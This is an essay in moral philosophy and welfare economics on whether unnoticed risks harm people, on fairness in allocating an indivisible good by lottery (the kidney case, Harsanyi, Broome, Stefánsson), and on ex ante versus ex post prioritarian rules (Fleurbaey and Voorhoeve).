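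The legal philosopher John Oberdiek instead explains the harm of being put at risk as a loss of autonomy. He draws on Joseph Raz's idea that a person can shape her own life only if she has enough acceptable options. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk takes away safe options, just as a trap hidden on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. When a bullet passes just beside a man's head, he has lost the option of moving safely to that side, whether or not he knows it. For a second or two, Beth took away Adam's option of stepping safely off the kerb.

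Placani agrees that risks can limit people's options but doubts that this is what makes the worst cases bad. A woman who learns that someone tried to shoot her would hardly complain that she had lost the option of stepping to the left. A target in a coma has no such option to lose, yet shooting at him is clearly still wrong. It is also unclear on Oberdiek's account why a large risk is worse than a small one, since the path is unsafe whether the trap on it works one time in two hundred or every other time.

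Placani's own account is about dignity, and it covers only risks that one person intentionally imposes on another, without consent and in order to cause harm. If a daughter shoots at her mother and a passing car blocks the shot, Placani thinks the mother is worse off even if she never finds out, because her daughter has treated her as a target and so denied her equal moral worth. Beth does not intend to harm Adam. Placani accepts that reckless or negligent risks may also damage a person's dignity, but she does not try to say which ones do, so her argument leaves Adam's case open.

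Rowe replies that the daughter's insult does not depend on any real risk. If she had loaded a blank by mistake, she would have shown her mother the same contempt while putting her in no danger. So if the mother was harmed, the harm came from how her daughter treated her and would exist without the risk.

### When would the harm begin?

Rowe's main objection to all these accounts is that a risk cannot interfere with a person's interests in the way needed to set them back.

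Rowe first considers risk as a degree of belief. In his example, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who has not seen her. She believes one chamber holds a bullet, but it holds a blank. She pulls the trigger thinking she has a one in six chance of killing him, though the gun could not have shot him. The risk exists only in her mind, and Rowe does not see how that could set back Adam's interests. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, notes a possible exception, since Adam may have an interest in Beth's loving him, and her love would also exist only in her mind. Stefánsson's own defence does not rely on this exception.

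The alternative is to treat risk as a fact about the world, independent of what anyone believes. To examine this view, Rowe imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls, connected to a loaded gun that points at Adam. If ball 13 comes out, the gun fires. Suppose another ball comes out and Adam never learns of the machine. If the risk harmed him, the harm must have begun at some point. It cannot have begun when Beth set up the machine, because Adam ran no risk until she switched it on, or when the ball came out, because no risk remained once the outcome was settled.

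The remaining possibility is that the harm began when Beth pressed the start button and the balls began to tumble. Rowe objects by imagining a perfect predictor who knows every relevant cause and can foresee that ball 13 will stay in the machine. A guardian who looked after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, but would have a reason to pay if the tumbling balls were themselves harming Adam.

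Stefánsson accepts that this works in a deterministic world if risk means a frequency, but proposes defining risk by objective probability, meaning the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as anyone could. Such a probability, like a temperature, depends on facts outside anyone's mind. Hot weather can make it unsafe for someone to go running whether or not she has looked at a thermometer, and Stefánsson thinks an undetected heart condition can set back her interest in safety in the same way, even if it never causes her any trouble.

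On this definition, the harm to Adam begins when Beth presses the button, provided that doing so gives ball 13 a real chance of coming out. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner would make the same prediction as the predictor, so ball 13 has no chance of coming out and Adam is not at risk. Rowe's example therefore cannot show that a risk is harmless.

The reply meets Rowe's objection but may not help Adam. If an ideal reasoner could have known, as Beth started her car, that she would miss him, then on Stefánsson's definition he was never at risk and she did not harm him. If an ideal reasoner would still have been unsure, then he was at risk and she harmed him. Whether Adam was harmed therefore depends on how predictable a swerving car is to an ideal reasoner, which neither he nor Beth could find out. Rowe makes a related point that objective risk in general gives people little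 guidance because they usually cannot tell how large it is.

The fact that guardians who lack the prediction would certainly pay to stop the machine does not show that the risk itself is a harm. If the shooting counts as 100 units of harm, preventing a one in twenty chance of it is already worth 5 units. If the risk is a further harm, the guardian should pay more than 5, and it is hard to see how the extra payment would benefit someone who will never know about the machine.

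### Harm through fear

In an earlier paper, Maheshwari concluded that risk harms people only through its effects, such as fear or the trouble of taking precautions. On this view, Beth's driving did not harm Adam, because he noticed nothing. It would have harmed him, even though she missed, if he had seen the headlights, jumped into a hedge and slept badly for a month.

Maheshwari objects to Finkelstein's account partly because a person belongs to many groups with different rates of harm. Suppose one in 200 pedestrians gets hit when a drunk driver passes this close, but only one in ten million gets hit on an ordinary evening. Adam belongs to both groups. If he minds a chance of one in 200 but not one in ten million, then, unlike with a physical harm such as a bruise, whether Beth harmed him depends on how we describe the evening.

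Maheshwari also argues that the risk may not have caused the distress of a person in danger. If the chance of a collision was one in a thousand and Adam thought it was one in two, his fear may be due to his mistake. This argument seems too strict for a near miss, since a car swerving towards a pedestrian will frighten him whatever the odds. It fits Happyville better, where the residents' fear has little to do with any danger in the water.

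### Why Beth is still in the wrong

Rowe denies that the risk harmed Adam but thinks Beth may still have wronged him, though less seriously than if the risk were a harm. In his example with the blank, Beth wrongs Adam by firing what she believes is a loaded gun, although she puts him in no danger. Rowe also mentions David McCarthy's argument that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk that did no harm, so Adam might have a claim to money without having been harmed.

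Several philosophers have tried to explain the wrong without calling the risk a harm. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, reject both the harm account and the autonomy account. On their view, risking an act is wrong because of whatever makes the act itself wrong. The reasons against killing a pedestrian, such as what he would lose, are therefore also reasons against risking killing him. Maheshwari's recent proposal is similar but appeals to the general fact that killing is wrong.

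Both versions explain why it is worse to risk killing someone than to risk bruising him, other things being equal. They also permit ordinary driving. A sober driver imposes a small risk of death on everyone she passes, and the reasons against killing are also reasons against imposing that risk, but the benefits of driving usually outweigh them. Beth imposed a much larger risk and could have taken a taxi.

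Bowen's *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* examines cases in which someone seems to violate a person's right against harm without harming him. One explanation is that the right covers what could easily have happened as well as what did. A ball in a hollow and a ball on the tip of a cone may both be at rest, but a slight breeze would move only the second. While Beth was driving past, Adam was like the ball on the cone. He can complain that she made his safety depend on luck, without claiming that he lost anything.

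### Counting unnoticed risks in an allocation

If risk is a harm, its distribution matters in the same way as the distribution of burns or illnesses, and it also adds to the total harm, which creates a problem. Suppose two people face the same electric shock, which would do 100 units of harm, and one has a 50 percent chance of getting it and the other a 25 percent chance. If the harm of a risk is proportional to its probability, they suffer 50 and 25 units even if neither gets the shock. If both get it, their totals are 150 and 125, although the shocks were identical.

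Finkelstein and Placani avoid this by saying that an injury absorbs the risk that led to it. Placani compares the risk to a seed, which is no longer separate from the plant once the plant has grown. On this view, both people suffer 100 units of harm in total. But the first had already lost 50 units by being in danger and the second only 25, so the same shock makes the first person worse off by another 50 and the second by another 75.

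Even if we accept absorption, the factory manager's options no longer have equal total harm. Quietly picking Tom still gives a total of 1. If she draws lots in secret, one worker suffers the burn and the other nine each suffer 0.1 for having been at risk, for a total of 1.9. When n people have equal chances of suffering one harm, the total is 2 − 1/n, which rises towards 2 as n grows. The extra 1 − 1/n equals the total stress in the snake-game formula, although nobody feels stress in the secret draw. Anyone who thinks that risk is a harm therefore has a reason to object to the secret lottery. The lottery narrows the gap between the burned worker and the rest from 1 to 0.9, but only by making the other nine worse off.

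If risk harms people only through distress, the secret draw is no better or worse than quietly picking Tom, and some complaints become harder to explain. Suppose the manager secretly draws lots among only the three agency workers, and the two who are not chosen never hear about it. On this view she did not harm those two, so any complaint they have must be that she treated them unfairly.

The reasons Beth wronged Adam do not by themselves explain the two agency workers' complaint against the manager. Beth should not have endangered Adam at all, and she would have wronged him even if she had endangered everyone else in the street equally. The manager had to expose somebody, so the agency workers can object only that she gave them more of the danger than their colleagues without good reason. They could make this objection whether or not a risk is a harm, but they need a principle about how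 to divide chances, which the wrongness of burning people does not provide.

Regulators face the same question when they limit how much risk any one person may bear. Suppose a plant can expose either a hundred neighbours to a 1 percent chance of fatal cancer or ten thousand people to a 0.01 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but a cap of 0.1 percent per person would rule out the first option. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that regulators have no moral basis for relying on risk understood as a frequency. If he is right, an agency cannot defend the cap by saying that the risk itself harms the hundred neighbours more than it would harm the ten thousand. It could still argue that nobody should have to bear so large a share of the danger for everyone else's benefit.

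## One kidney for two patients

The agency workers at the factory could object to the manager's secret draw only by appealing to a principle about how to divide chances. Philosophers and economists have often looked for such a principle by considering a benefit that nobody can divide. In an example of Stefánsson's, Annabelle and Beatrice will both die without a new kidney, and the hospital has only one and will not get another in time. The women would benefit equally from it, and neither has a stronger claim on other grounds. The doctor can give the kidney to Annabelle outright or toss a fair coin for it.

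Exactly one woman will die whatever the doctor does, so the expected and actual numbers of deaths are both one. Many people still think it is better to toss a coin than to give the kidney straight to Annabelle. The doctor can explain to Beatrice why only one patient can have the kidney, but without a toss she cannot explain why Beatrice had no chance of getting it.

### Why outcomes alone cannot favour the toss

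| Doctor's choice | If the coin would land heads | If the coin would land tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Annabelle lives | Beatrice lives |
| Give the kidney to Annabelle | Annabelle lives | Annabelle lives |

If the coin would land heads, the toss and the outright gift have the same result. If it would land tails, one saves Beatrice and the other saves Annabelle, and these results are equally good because nothing relevant distinguishes the women. *State dominance* is the principle that if one option's outcome is at least as good as another's however the uncertainty turns out, the first option is at least as good overall. Here each option's outcome is at least as good as the other's however the coin lands, so the two options must be equally good. By the same reasoning, a coin that favoured Annabelle 99 times in 100 would be as good as a fair one.

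The main theories of distribution satisfy state dominance in their ex post forms. Utilitarians add up well-being in each outcome, prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off, and some egalitarians rank outcomes by inequality. All of them score each outcome separately and then average the scores, weighted by probability. An outcome in which one woman lives and the other dies gets the same score whichever woman lives, so the average is the same whatever each woman's chance of living.

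### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Harsanyi (1955) gave a formal foundation for this way of judging in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and it has three assumptions.

The first assumption is that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, these require a person to rank all lotteries consistently and to keep the same ranking of two lotteries when someone mixes each with a third in the same proportion. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the lottery with the highest average utility. The second assumption is that an observer who judges on behalf of society satisfies the same axioms. The third is the Pareto principle.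 If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer must be too, and if somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the observer must prefer it too.

The conclusion is that the observer's value for any lottery p is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b, with every weight a above zero.

The two patients illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose each cares only about her own survival, and let the observer's value be 0 if both die, x if only Annabelle lives, y if only Beatrice lives, and z if both live. Compare a coin toss that decides which of the two lives with one that decides whether both live or both die. Each woman has an even chance of survival under either toss, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto principle the observer must be indifferent as well. The observer averages over heads and tails,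 so the first toss is worth (x + y)/2 and the second is worth z/2. Therefore z = x + y, and the value of saving both women is the sum of the values of saving each. The general proof extends this reasoning to all outcomes and any number of people. The observer must also be indifferent between one certain death and an even chance of two deaths or none.

The theorem does not show that the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that Harsanyi at first accepted that different observers might weight people differently. The economist Amartya Sen also doubted that the utilities in the theorem measure how well off people are. If a man prefers an even chance of $1,000 to a certain $500, the second $500 may matter more to him than the first, or he may just enjoy gambling. The axioms do not distinguish these explanations. Mongin and Pivato reply that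 this shows only that the utilities might not measure well-being, and that further assumptions could ensure that they do.

### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, attacked the assumption that Harsanyi's observer follows the axioms for individual choice. If life counts as 1 and death as 0, the toss is worth ½(1 + 0) + ½(0 + 1) = 1, and the outright gift is also worth 1, so an observer who follows the axioms must be indifferent. Diamond thought the observer should prefer the toss because it gives the second person a "fair shake", and concluded that the axioms do not apply to choices made for society.

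In his 1975 reply, Harsanyi argued, as Mongin and Pivato report, that a person who chooses for society must meet the same standards of rationality as one who chooses for himself. Sen answered that this assumes what those standards are, though Diamond's example puts them in question.

Harsanyi also argued that Diamond's story starts too late, because a "great lottery of life" has already settled who would be Annabelle and who would be Beatrice. Before that lottery, each woman had the same chance of being the patient the doctor picks, so giving one of them the kidney outright is also the result of a fair draw, and a coin toss would not make it fairer.

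This reply would excuse too much. A doctor who gave every spare kidney to her own relatives could say that anyone might have been born into her family. The factory manager could tell Tom that he had his fair chance at birth. Mongin and Pivato also cite Grant and colleagues, who argue that uncertainty about who you will be need not follow the same rules as uncertainty about what will happen to you. If so, an equal chance of being Annabelle does not make up for having no chance of a kidney as Beatrice.

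### Claims in proportion

The philosopher John Broome explains the appeal of the toss with a theory about claims. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller describes a claim as a reason to give someone a good, where that reason is a duty owed to the person. A hospital might have many reasons to save Annabelle, such as the work she would go on to do, but only what it owes to her gives her a claim. On Broome's theory, fairness requires that people receive a good in proportion to the strength of their claims, so people with equal claims should receive equal shares.

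The kidney can't be divided between the two women, so the only perfectly fair choice is to give it to neither, since both would then get the same amount. Broome accepts this, because fairness is only one consideration among several. There is also a separate requirement to satisfy claims, and saving a life justifies a good deal of unfairness. Piller notes that fairness can outweigh the other considerations when less is at stake. Two children who disagree about a family outing may prefer staying at home to drawing lots and watching the other one win, and on Broome's theory staying at home is fairer.

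The toss ranks second to giving the kidney to nobody. One woman still gets the whole kidney and the other gets none, but the toss treats their claims equally in the only way available, by giving them equal chances. Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that Broome recommends a weighted lottery when claims differ in strength. If Beatrice's claim were twice as strong as Annabelle's, Beatrice would have a two-in-three chance of getting the kidney.

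One objection to Broome's account is that a chance is a strange substitute for a kidney. Beatrice wants the chance only because she wants to live, and if the coin lands heads, she is left with nothing. This resembles the argument that Adam lost nothing when Beth's car missed him. But Broome's account need not imply that Beatrice dies better off for having had a chance. On his view, fairness concerns how the doctor treats one claimant compared with another, and a doctor who tosses a coin treats Annabelle and Beatrice more equally than one who gives Annabelle the kidney without giving Beatrice a chance.

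Broome also reconciles the toss with Harsanyi's axioms by describing the outcomes more fully. If the doctor passes Beatrice over, the outcome includes both her death and the unfairness she suffered. If that unfairness counts for a tenth of a life, the outright gift is worth 0.9 whichever way the coin would have landed. The toss is worth 1, so it is better by state dominance.

If people could add anything to the description of an outcome, they could make any choice fit state dominance, and the principle would rule nothing out. To prevent this, Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Stefánsson thinks neither way of describing outcomes, with unfairness or without it, is uniquely correct. He leaves unfairness out because he wants to ask what attitude a planner should take to risk, and putting that attitude into the outcomes would settle the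 question in advance.

### Ahmed and Bogart

Economists apply the Pigou-Dalton principle to well-being, which holds that if one person is better off than another by at least a given amount, it is better to give that amount to the worse-off person. Stefánsson's own principle extends this idea to chances of survival. In his example, Ahmed has a 0.5 chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has a 0.667 chance. They are alike in every other way that matters, and a planner can raise one man's chance by 0.1.

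| Who gets the extra 0.1 | Ahmed's chance | Bogart's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 0.6 | 0.667 | 1.267 |
| Bogart | 0.5 | 0.767 | 1.267 |

Stefánsson thinks the planner should help Ahmed. She could tell Bogart that his claim is weaker because he is already more likely to live, but she could not give Ahmed a similar reason if she helped Bogart. The principle behind this is weak, since it does not apply when the planner could do more for one man than for the other, or when one of them would have a better life if he survived. It is even compatible with using equality of chances only to break ties.

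The principle also applies to the kidney case. If Annabelle starts with a 0.5 chance of getting the kidney and Beatrice with none, the doctor can add 0.5 to Annabelle's chance by giving her the kidney, or to Beatrice's by tossing a coin. Beatrice's chance is lower, so the toss is better. With a further assumption about adding up small benefits, Stefánsson also uses the principle to defend rescuing a trapped miner.

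The kidney case is a cleaner test than the example of the two men because one woman lives and one dies whoever receives the kidney. In the other example, if Ahmed's and Bogart's deaths are independent events, the chance that both men live or both die is 53.3 percent if Ahmed is helped and 50 percent if Bogart is helped. An egalitarian who looks only at outcomes could favour helping Ahmed for that reason.

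### Ann and Bell

Anyone who accepts Stefánsson's principle must reject state dominance, because the outcomes of the toss and the gift are equally good in every state. He argues that we should reject it anyway. Suppose Ann likes to take risks with her own well-being and Bell does not. A planner can give either of them an even chance of a well-being level of 30 or 70, and give the other a certain 50.

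| Option | Person | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles | Ann | 30 | 70 |
| | Bell | 50 | 50 |
| Bell gambles | Ann | 50 | 50 |
| | Bell | 30 | 70 |

Both women prefer the option in which Ann gambles. But in each state, the two options have the same pair of numbers with the names swapped. An impartial planner should not care which woman has which number, so by state dominance the planner must be indifferent between the options. Stefánsson compares this to not caring whether Ann gets the vanilla ice cream she likes and Bell the chocolate, or the other way round.

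A planner sometimes has good reason to ignore a unanimous preference. Mongin and Pivato give a case in which two people both like a bet only because they disagree about the odds. They back opposite results, and each is 60 percent sure of winning. Each stands to gain 20 or lose 10, and so expects to gain 8. Ann and Bell know the odds and agree on them, so a planner can't ignore their preference for this reason.

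Harsanyi can reply that the numbers are utilities, which are determined by people's choices between gambles. If Ann prefers the gamble to a certain result and Bell prefers the certain result, that result must be worth less than 50 to Ann, say 45, and more than 50 to Bell, say 55. The totals are then 85 in the first state and 125 in the second if Ann gambles, and 75 and 115 if Bell does. State dominance therefore favours letting Ann gamble, and the conflict disappears.

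Stefánsson therefore needs a measure of well-being that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. He suggests asking people to compare exchanges, such as whether they would rather swap an orange for an apple or one car for another. Enough consistent answers determine a scale without asking people about gambles. He treats the choice between the two measures as a choice between packages of assumptions, and does not claim that his is the only reasonable one.

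Even if the argument succeeds, it gives the toss only limited support. Ann and Bell both want the option that state dominance fails to favour, but Annabelle does not want the doctor to toss a coin, because the toss halves her chance of living. Respect for people's preferences therefore cannot justify the toss. The example may show that state dominance has exceptions, but only an argument about fairness can show that the kidney case is one of them. Stefánsson argues that once a planner has accepted some exceptions, it is hard to see why unequal chances should not be another.

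### A toss that nobody hears about

The coin toss might give Beatrice hope or spare her the pain of being passed over, but the arguments of Broome and Stefánsson for the toss don't depend on these effects. Suppose the doctor tosses the coin alone in her office on Monday night and tells the women on Tuesday who will get the kidney, just as she would have told them if she had simply picked Annabelle. As with the secret draw at the factory, nobody spends any time waiting. If the coin lands heads, the women's experiences are the same as if the doctor had picked Annabelle, and if it lands tails, their experiences are swapped. The arguments still apply because the two women had equal claims and equal chances.

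The doctor could also do the reverse by announcing a toss and using a two-headed coin. Both women would feel the same hope and worry as in a fair toss, but Beatrice would have no chance of getting the kidney. If hope were what made the toss better, the trick coin would be as good as a fair one, and hardly anyone would accept that.

Announcing a fair toss a week ahead, rather than telling the women at once that Annabelle will get the kidney, replaces Annabelle's relief and Beatrice's despair with a week of doubt for both. As with the Huntington's test, this lowers their total distress only if certain bad news is more than twice as distressing as an even chance of it. So their feelings may count for or against announcing the toss, depending on how they bear doubt.

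The weighting curve that Heidari and colleagues used does not settle the choice, because here too its ranking reverses between harms and benefits. It favours the toss if the policymaker counts the death as a harm, and giving the kidney outright if she counts the kidney as a benefit.

A secret toss also has a drawback, since Beatrice cannot tell it from favouritism. This is a good reason to toss the coin where both women can see it, just as officials held the 1969 draft lottery in front of cameras. The doctor could tell the women about the toss a minute beforehand, so that they could see the choice was random without waiting long.

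### Tossing the coin again

Giving the two patients equal chances raises a problem once the coin has landed. If it lands heads, Annabelle's chance of the kidney is 1 and Beatrice's is 0. Applied to those chances, Stefánsson's principle favours another toss, and it would do so after every toss until the operation. Anyone who prefers the toss therefore has to count the chances people have already had. The economist Mark Machina illustrates this with a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses argues that she should toss again, since she prefers a toss to simply giving the treat to either child, and she replies that he has had his chance.

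Most participants in an experiment in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) were less firm than the mother. At a laboratory in San Diego, 702 people divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families, whom they saw only in photographs. The family holding the winning ticket would receive a $10 donation. Each draw had twenty tickets. A computer had already allocated ten, often unevenly, and the participant allocated the other ten.

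Suppose the computer gave eight tickets to family A and two to family B. A participant who wanted equal chances overall would give two to A and eight to B, and most people did something like this. In the main treatments, some participants then learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, though not which one, and were unexpectedly allowed to change their allocation. One group of 71 people revised 68.3 percent of these choices, usually by splitting their own tickets five and five. Across the four main groups, the most common pattern, at 44.3 percent of choices, was to equalise the overall chances and then switch to an even split. Participants equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation, as the mother did, in only 17.2 percent of choices.

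The revision undoes the original aim. In the example, family A wins with probability 0.8 if one of the computer's tickets is drawn and 0.5 if one of the participant's is, so its overall probability of winning is 0.65.

The same thing could happen with the kidney. Suppose a hospital rule gives it to Annabelle if a coin lands heads and lets the doctor decide if it lands tails. A doctor who wants equal chances should plan to give it to Beatrice on tails. If the doctor instead tosses a second coin on tails, Annabelle's overall chance is 75 percent. Beatrice could fairly complain that the doctor gave them equal chances only after Annabelle had already had a chance that Beatrice did not.

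Andreoni and colleagues considered two explanations. Participants might want equal overall chances but give in to temptation later, in which case they should welcome a way to prevent themselves from revising. Or they might follow a simple rule of dividing equally whatever is still open, and see nothing inconsistent in applying it twice. The researchers let 72 people choose in advance whether to keep the option of revising. Participants gave up the option 40.6 percent of the time, kept it 30.2 percent of the time and were otherwise indifferent. But those who gave it up were mostly people who had not been revising. People who had switched to an even split at both earlier opportunities kept the option more than half the time and gave it up only 17 percent of the time.

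Another 46 people had to say in advance what should happen to their tickets if one of the tickets won. They asked for an even split in 57 percent of these plans and kept the division that equalised the overall chances in only 16 percent. This suggests that most of them were following a rule rather than simply changing their minds. They also cared about the result. When the researchers offered to enlarge the prize by $5 if participants gave all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, participants refused 47 percent of the time.

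The experiment supports the view that people value equal chances for reasons other than hope, since the participants were allocating tickets for strangers thousands of miles away and probably weren't thinking about how the draw would feel to the recipients. It gives less support to theories about people's chances over a whole process. Many participants seem to have wanted equality in whatever was undecided at the time, so their preference for a coin toss may not show that they think overall chances are what matter.

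### Equal before the draw and unequal after it

Governments already run many procedures that treat people equally in advance and unequally in the end. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, lists random tax audits, drug tests, airport searches, jury duty, and the lotteries for US green cards and the Vietnam draft. He notes that democracies more often insist on equal treatment ex post. Two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax, and courts read the constitutional guarantee of equal protection as a right to live under the same laws. Giving everyone an equal chance of living under harsher laws would not satisfy that guarantee.

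Manski recommends unequal treatment in some cases where nobody knows which of two policies is better. A planner who gives one treatment to part of a population and a different treatment to the rest limits the damage if one of them turns out badly. Medical trials split patients at random to learn which treatment works, and ethical rules allow this only while doctors have no good reason to think one is better. On the available evidence, then, a patient gives up nothing by being in one group rather than the other. Beatrice knows exactly what she loses if the coin lands heads, so the justification for trials does not apply to the toss.

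Scarcity also does less to force unequal treatment in audits than in the kidney case, because a tax office could audit nobody, or everyone if it had the staff. And the office has a reason to keep taxpayers guessing, since someone who knew he was not on this year's list could cheat safely. The doctor has no such reason to keep Beatrice uncertain, and can spare her most of the worry by tossing the coin as soon as the kidney arrives.

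## Deaths together or deaths scattered

With one kidney for two patients, exactly one woman dies whatever the doctor does. Other decisions affect whether people live or die together. Suppose Rosa and Sam have a disease that will soon kill them both, and their doctor can treat it in three ways. In option A, she gives both of them the same new drug, which has an even chance of saving both or neither. In option B, she has one dose of each of two drugs and knows that only one works, but not which. She gives one to Rosa and the other to Sam, so exactly one of them will live. In option C, she uses an older treatment that will certainly save both but leave them badly disabled.

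A healthy life counts as 1, death as 0, and life after the older treatment as 0.4. Each patient would therefore be indifferent between the older treatment and a 40 percent chance of a healthy life, and would prefer a 50 percent chance to the older treatment. Rosa has the same prospect in A as in B, and so does Sam. Both would rather have A or B than C.

### Three rules

Prioritarians can give extra weight to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding up. A gain from 0 to 0.25 then counts as much as a gain from 0.25 to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the result depends on the order of operations. Let u be a person's well-being, E the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, and M the average over people.

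- Ex ante prioritarianism: M[√E(u)]
- Ex post prioritarianism: E[M(√u)]
- Expected equally distributed equivalent: E[(M(√u))²]

Ex ante prioritarianism starts from each patient's expected well-being and, here, takes its square root. Expected well-being is 0.5 for both patients in A and B, which gives 0.71, and 0.4 in C, which gives 0.63.

Ex post prioritarianism starts from the outcomes. In A, the average of the two square roots is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it fails, so the expected value is 0.5. In B, one patient has 1 and the other 0 whichever drug works, so the average is always 0.5. In C, the average is 0.63 again.

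The third rule comes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2009). It scores each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual outcome. With square roots, this is the square of the average root. In A the patients always end up equal, so the equivalent is their shared level, 1 or 0, with an expected value of 0.5. In B the average root is 0.5, so the equivalent is 0.25, which means one healthy survivor and one death are as good as two people living at 0.25. In C everyone has 0.4, so the equivalent is 0.4.

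| Rule | A: both live or both die | B: exactly one dies | C: both sure of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarianism | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Ex post prioritarianism | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Values can only be compared within a row, because the rules use different scales. Of the three rules, only Fleurbaey's gives A and B different values.

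The patients' worry cannot explain why B should be worse than A. Rosa has an even chance of dying under either option, and if nobody tells her how Sam's fate relates to hers, she has the same wait under both. If she knows, B might feel worse because hoping to live means hoping that Sam dies, or A might feel worse because she fears for both of them. But Fleurbaey's rule would rank B below A even if both patients were unconscious until the result was known. Worry could count in favour of C, where there is nothing to wait for, but it would count equally against A and B.

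### Overruling both patients

Ex ante Pareto requires the doctor to rank A and B above C, since both patients have better prospects under A or B than under C. Ex ante prioritarianism also ranks A and B above C. Ex post prioritarianism violates the principle by ranking C above both A and B, and Fleurbaey's rule violates it by ranking C above B. The stronger version of the principle that Harsanyi used also requires indifference between A and B, because each patient is indifferent between them. Fleurbaey's rule violates this requirement too.

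The conflict depends on how bad the older treatment is. All three rules would rank it last if it left the patients at 0.2 and first if it left them at 0.6. Between 0.25 and 0.5, ex post prioritarianism goes against the patients' preferences on both drugs, and Fleurbaey's rule does so only on B.

Fleurbaey thinks a concern for equality cannot justify overruling Rosa and Sam on A. They end up equal under both A and C, so there is no inequality to prevent. Ex post prioritarianism would also impose the older treatment on Rosa if she were the only patient.

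Ex ante prioritarianism has the opposite fault. It ranks B above C, but if the doctor learned which drug worked, it would score C (0.63) above B (0.5), whichever drug it was. Fleurbaey gives a larger example in which climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution is much worse than without the change. If the two possibilities balance out for each person, the change is harmless under a rule based only on people's expected well-being, but the result is a disaster under the same rule whichever possibility comes true.

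Fleurbaey proves that a rule can avoid both faults only by averaging equally distributed equivalents. The proof assumes a form of dominance, like the principle in the kidney case, and two weak forms of Pareto, one for risks that leave everyone equal in every outcome and one for choices without risk. For B, dominance lets the doctor replace each outcome with its equivalent, so B is as good as both patients getting 0.25 for certain. Everyone is now equal in every outcome, so she can compare 0.25 with 0.4. The proof does not settle how much extra weight the worse off should get. With none, the equivalent is the ordinary average and the rule is utilitarian.

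### Deciding with full information

Fleurbaey would overrule the patients on B because their agreement depends on their lack of information. If they knew which drug worked, the patient due to get it would choose B and the other would choose C. The doctor cannot tell which patient is which, but she knows that B would leave one healthy survivor and one death, and an impartial judge needs no more than that. In A, the patients would still agree if they knew whether the drug worked, but the doctor cannot tell what they would agree on.

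In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) develop the argument with a case about two ten-year-old boys who are going blind. Teresa, a stranger, can make only one of two medicines. The first would leave both boys with considerably impaired sight and a well-being of 0.8 each. The second would leave one boy with perfect sight (1) and the other severely impaired (0.65), with each boy equally likely to get the better outcome. Each boy's expected well-being is 0.825 with the second medicine, so ex ante Pareto favours it.

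Teresa could tell each boy that she chose the risky medicine for his sake, as a guardian with her information would have done. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a better guardian would know how the medicine would turn out, and that if each boy had such a guardian, one of the two would object. If Teresa could find out the result without any trouble, she would have to do so, and she could not defend her choice to the unlucky boy by saying that she had not looked. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if she knew which boy would do badly, she would choose the equal medicine, whichever boy it was, so they think she should choose it now.

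The argument depends on that assumption. With the square-root weighting, levels of 1 and 0.65 are equivalent to 0.816 for each boy, slightly more than 0.8, so Teresa would choose the risky medicine even with full information. For the argument to work, she has to care more about the worse-off boy than the square root implies.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also let Teresa count a fair chance as part of the outcome, as Broome did in the kidney case. She then has to ask whether it is better for both boys to be considerably impaired than for one to be sighted and the other, who had a fair chance, to be severely impaired. Her answer will be the same whichever boy is lucky.

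Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, show that any ex post rule that gives any weight to equality will conflict with ex ante Pareto in some situation. In their example, one policy gives 900 units of well-being to either Janet or John, with even chances, while another gives each of them 400 for certain. They accept the conflict because they think anyone who judges policies only by people's well-being should look at how people actually end up.

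### In defence of the patients' choice

Defenders of ex ante Pareto can appeal to autonomy, since Rosa and Sam are adults and both want B. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve question whether following a poorly informed preference promotes autonomy, and add that people's autonomy covers only choices they have a right to make. Teresa owns her medicines, so she violates nobody's autonomy by handing out the one she thinks best. But patients have a right to refuse treatment, so this reply would not justify the doctor in forcing the older treatment on Rosa and Sam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that someone acting as the agent of both people may have good reason to do what both prefer.

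It is harder to say how public officials should decide. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine breast screening every two years for women aged 40 to 49, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Screening would still have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors should not advise a woman to have a test that she can expect to do her more harm than good. But they think the Task Force also had a duty to the women who end up worst off, so the small expected gain for everyone from forgoing screening did not settle the matter.

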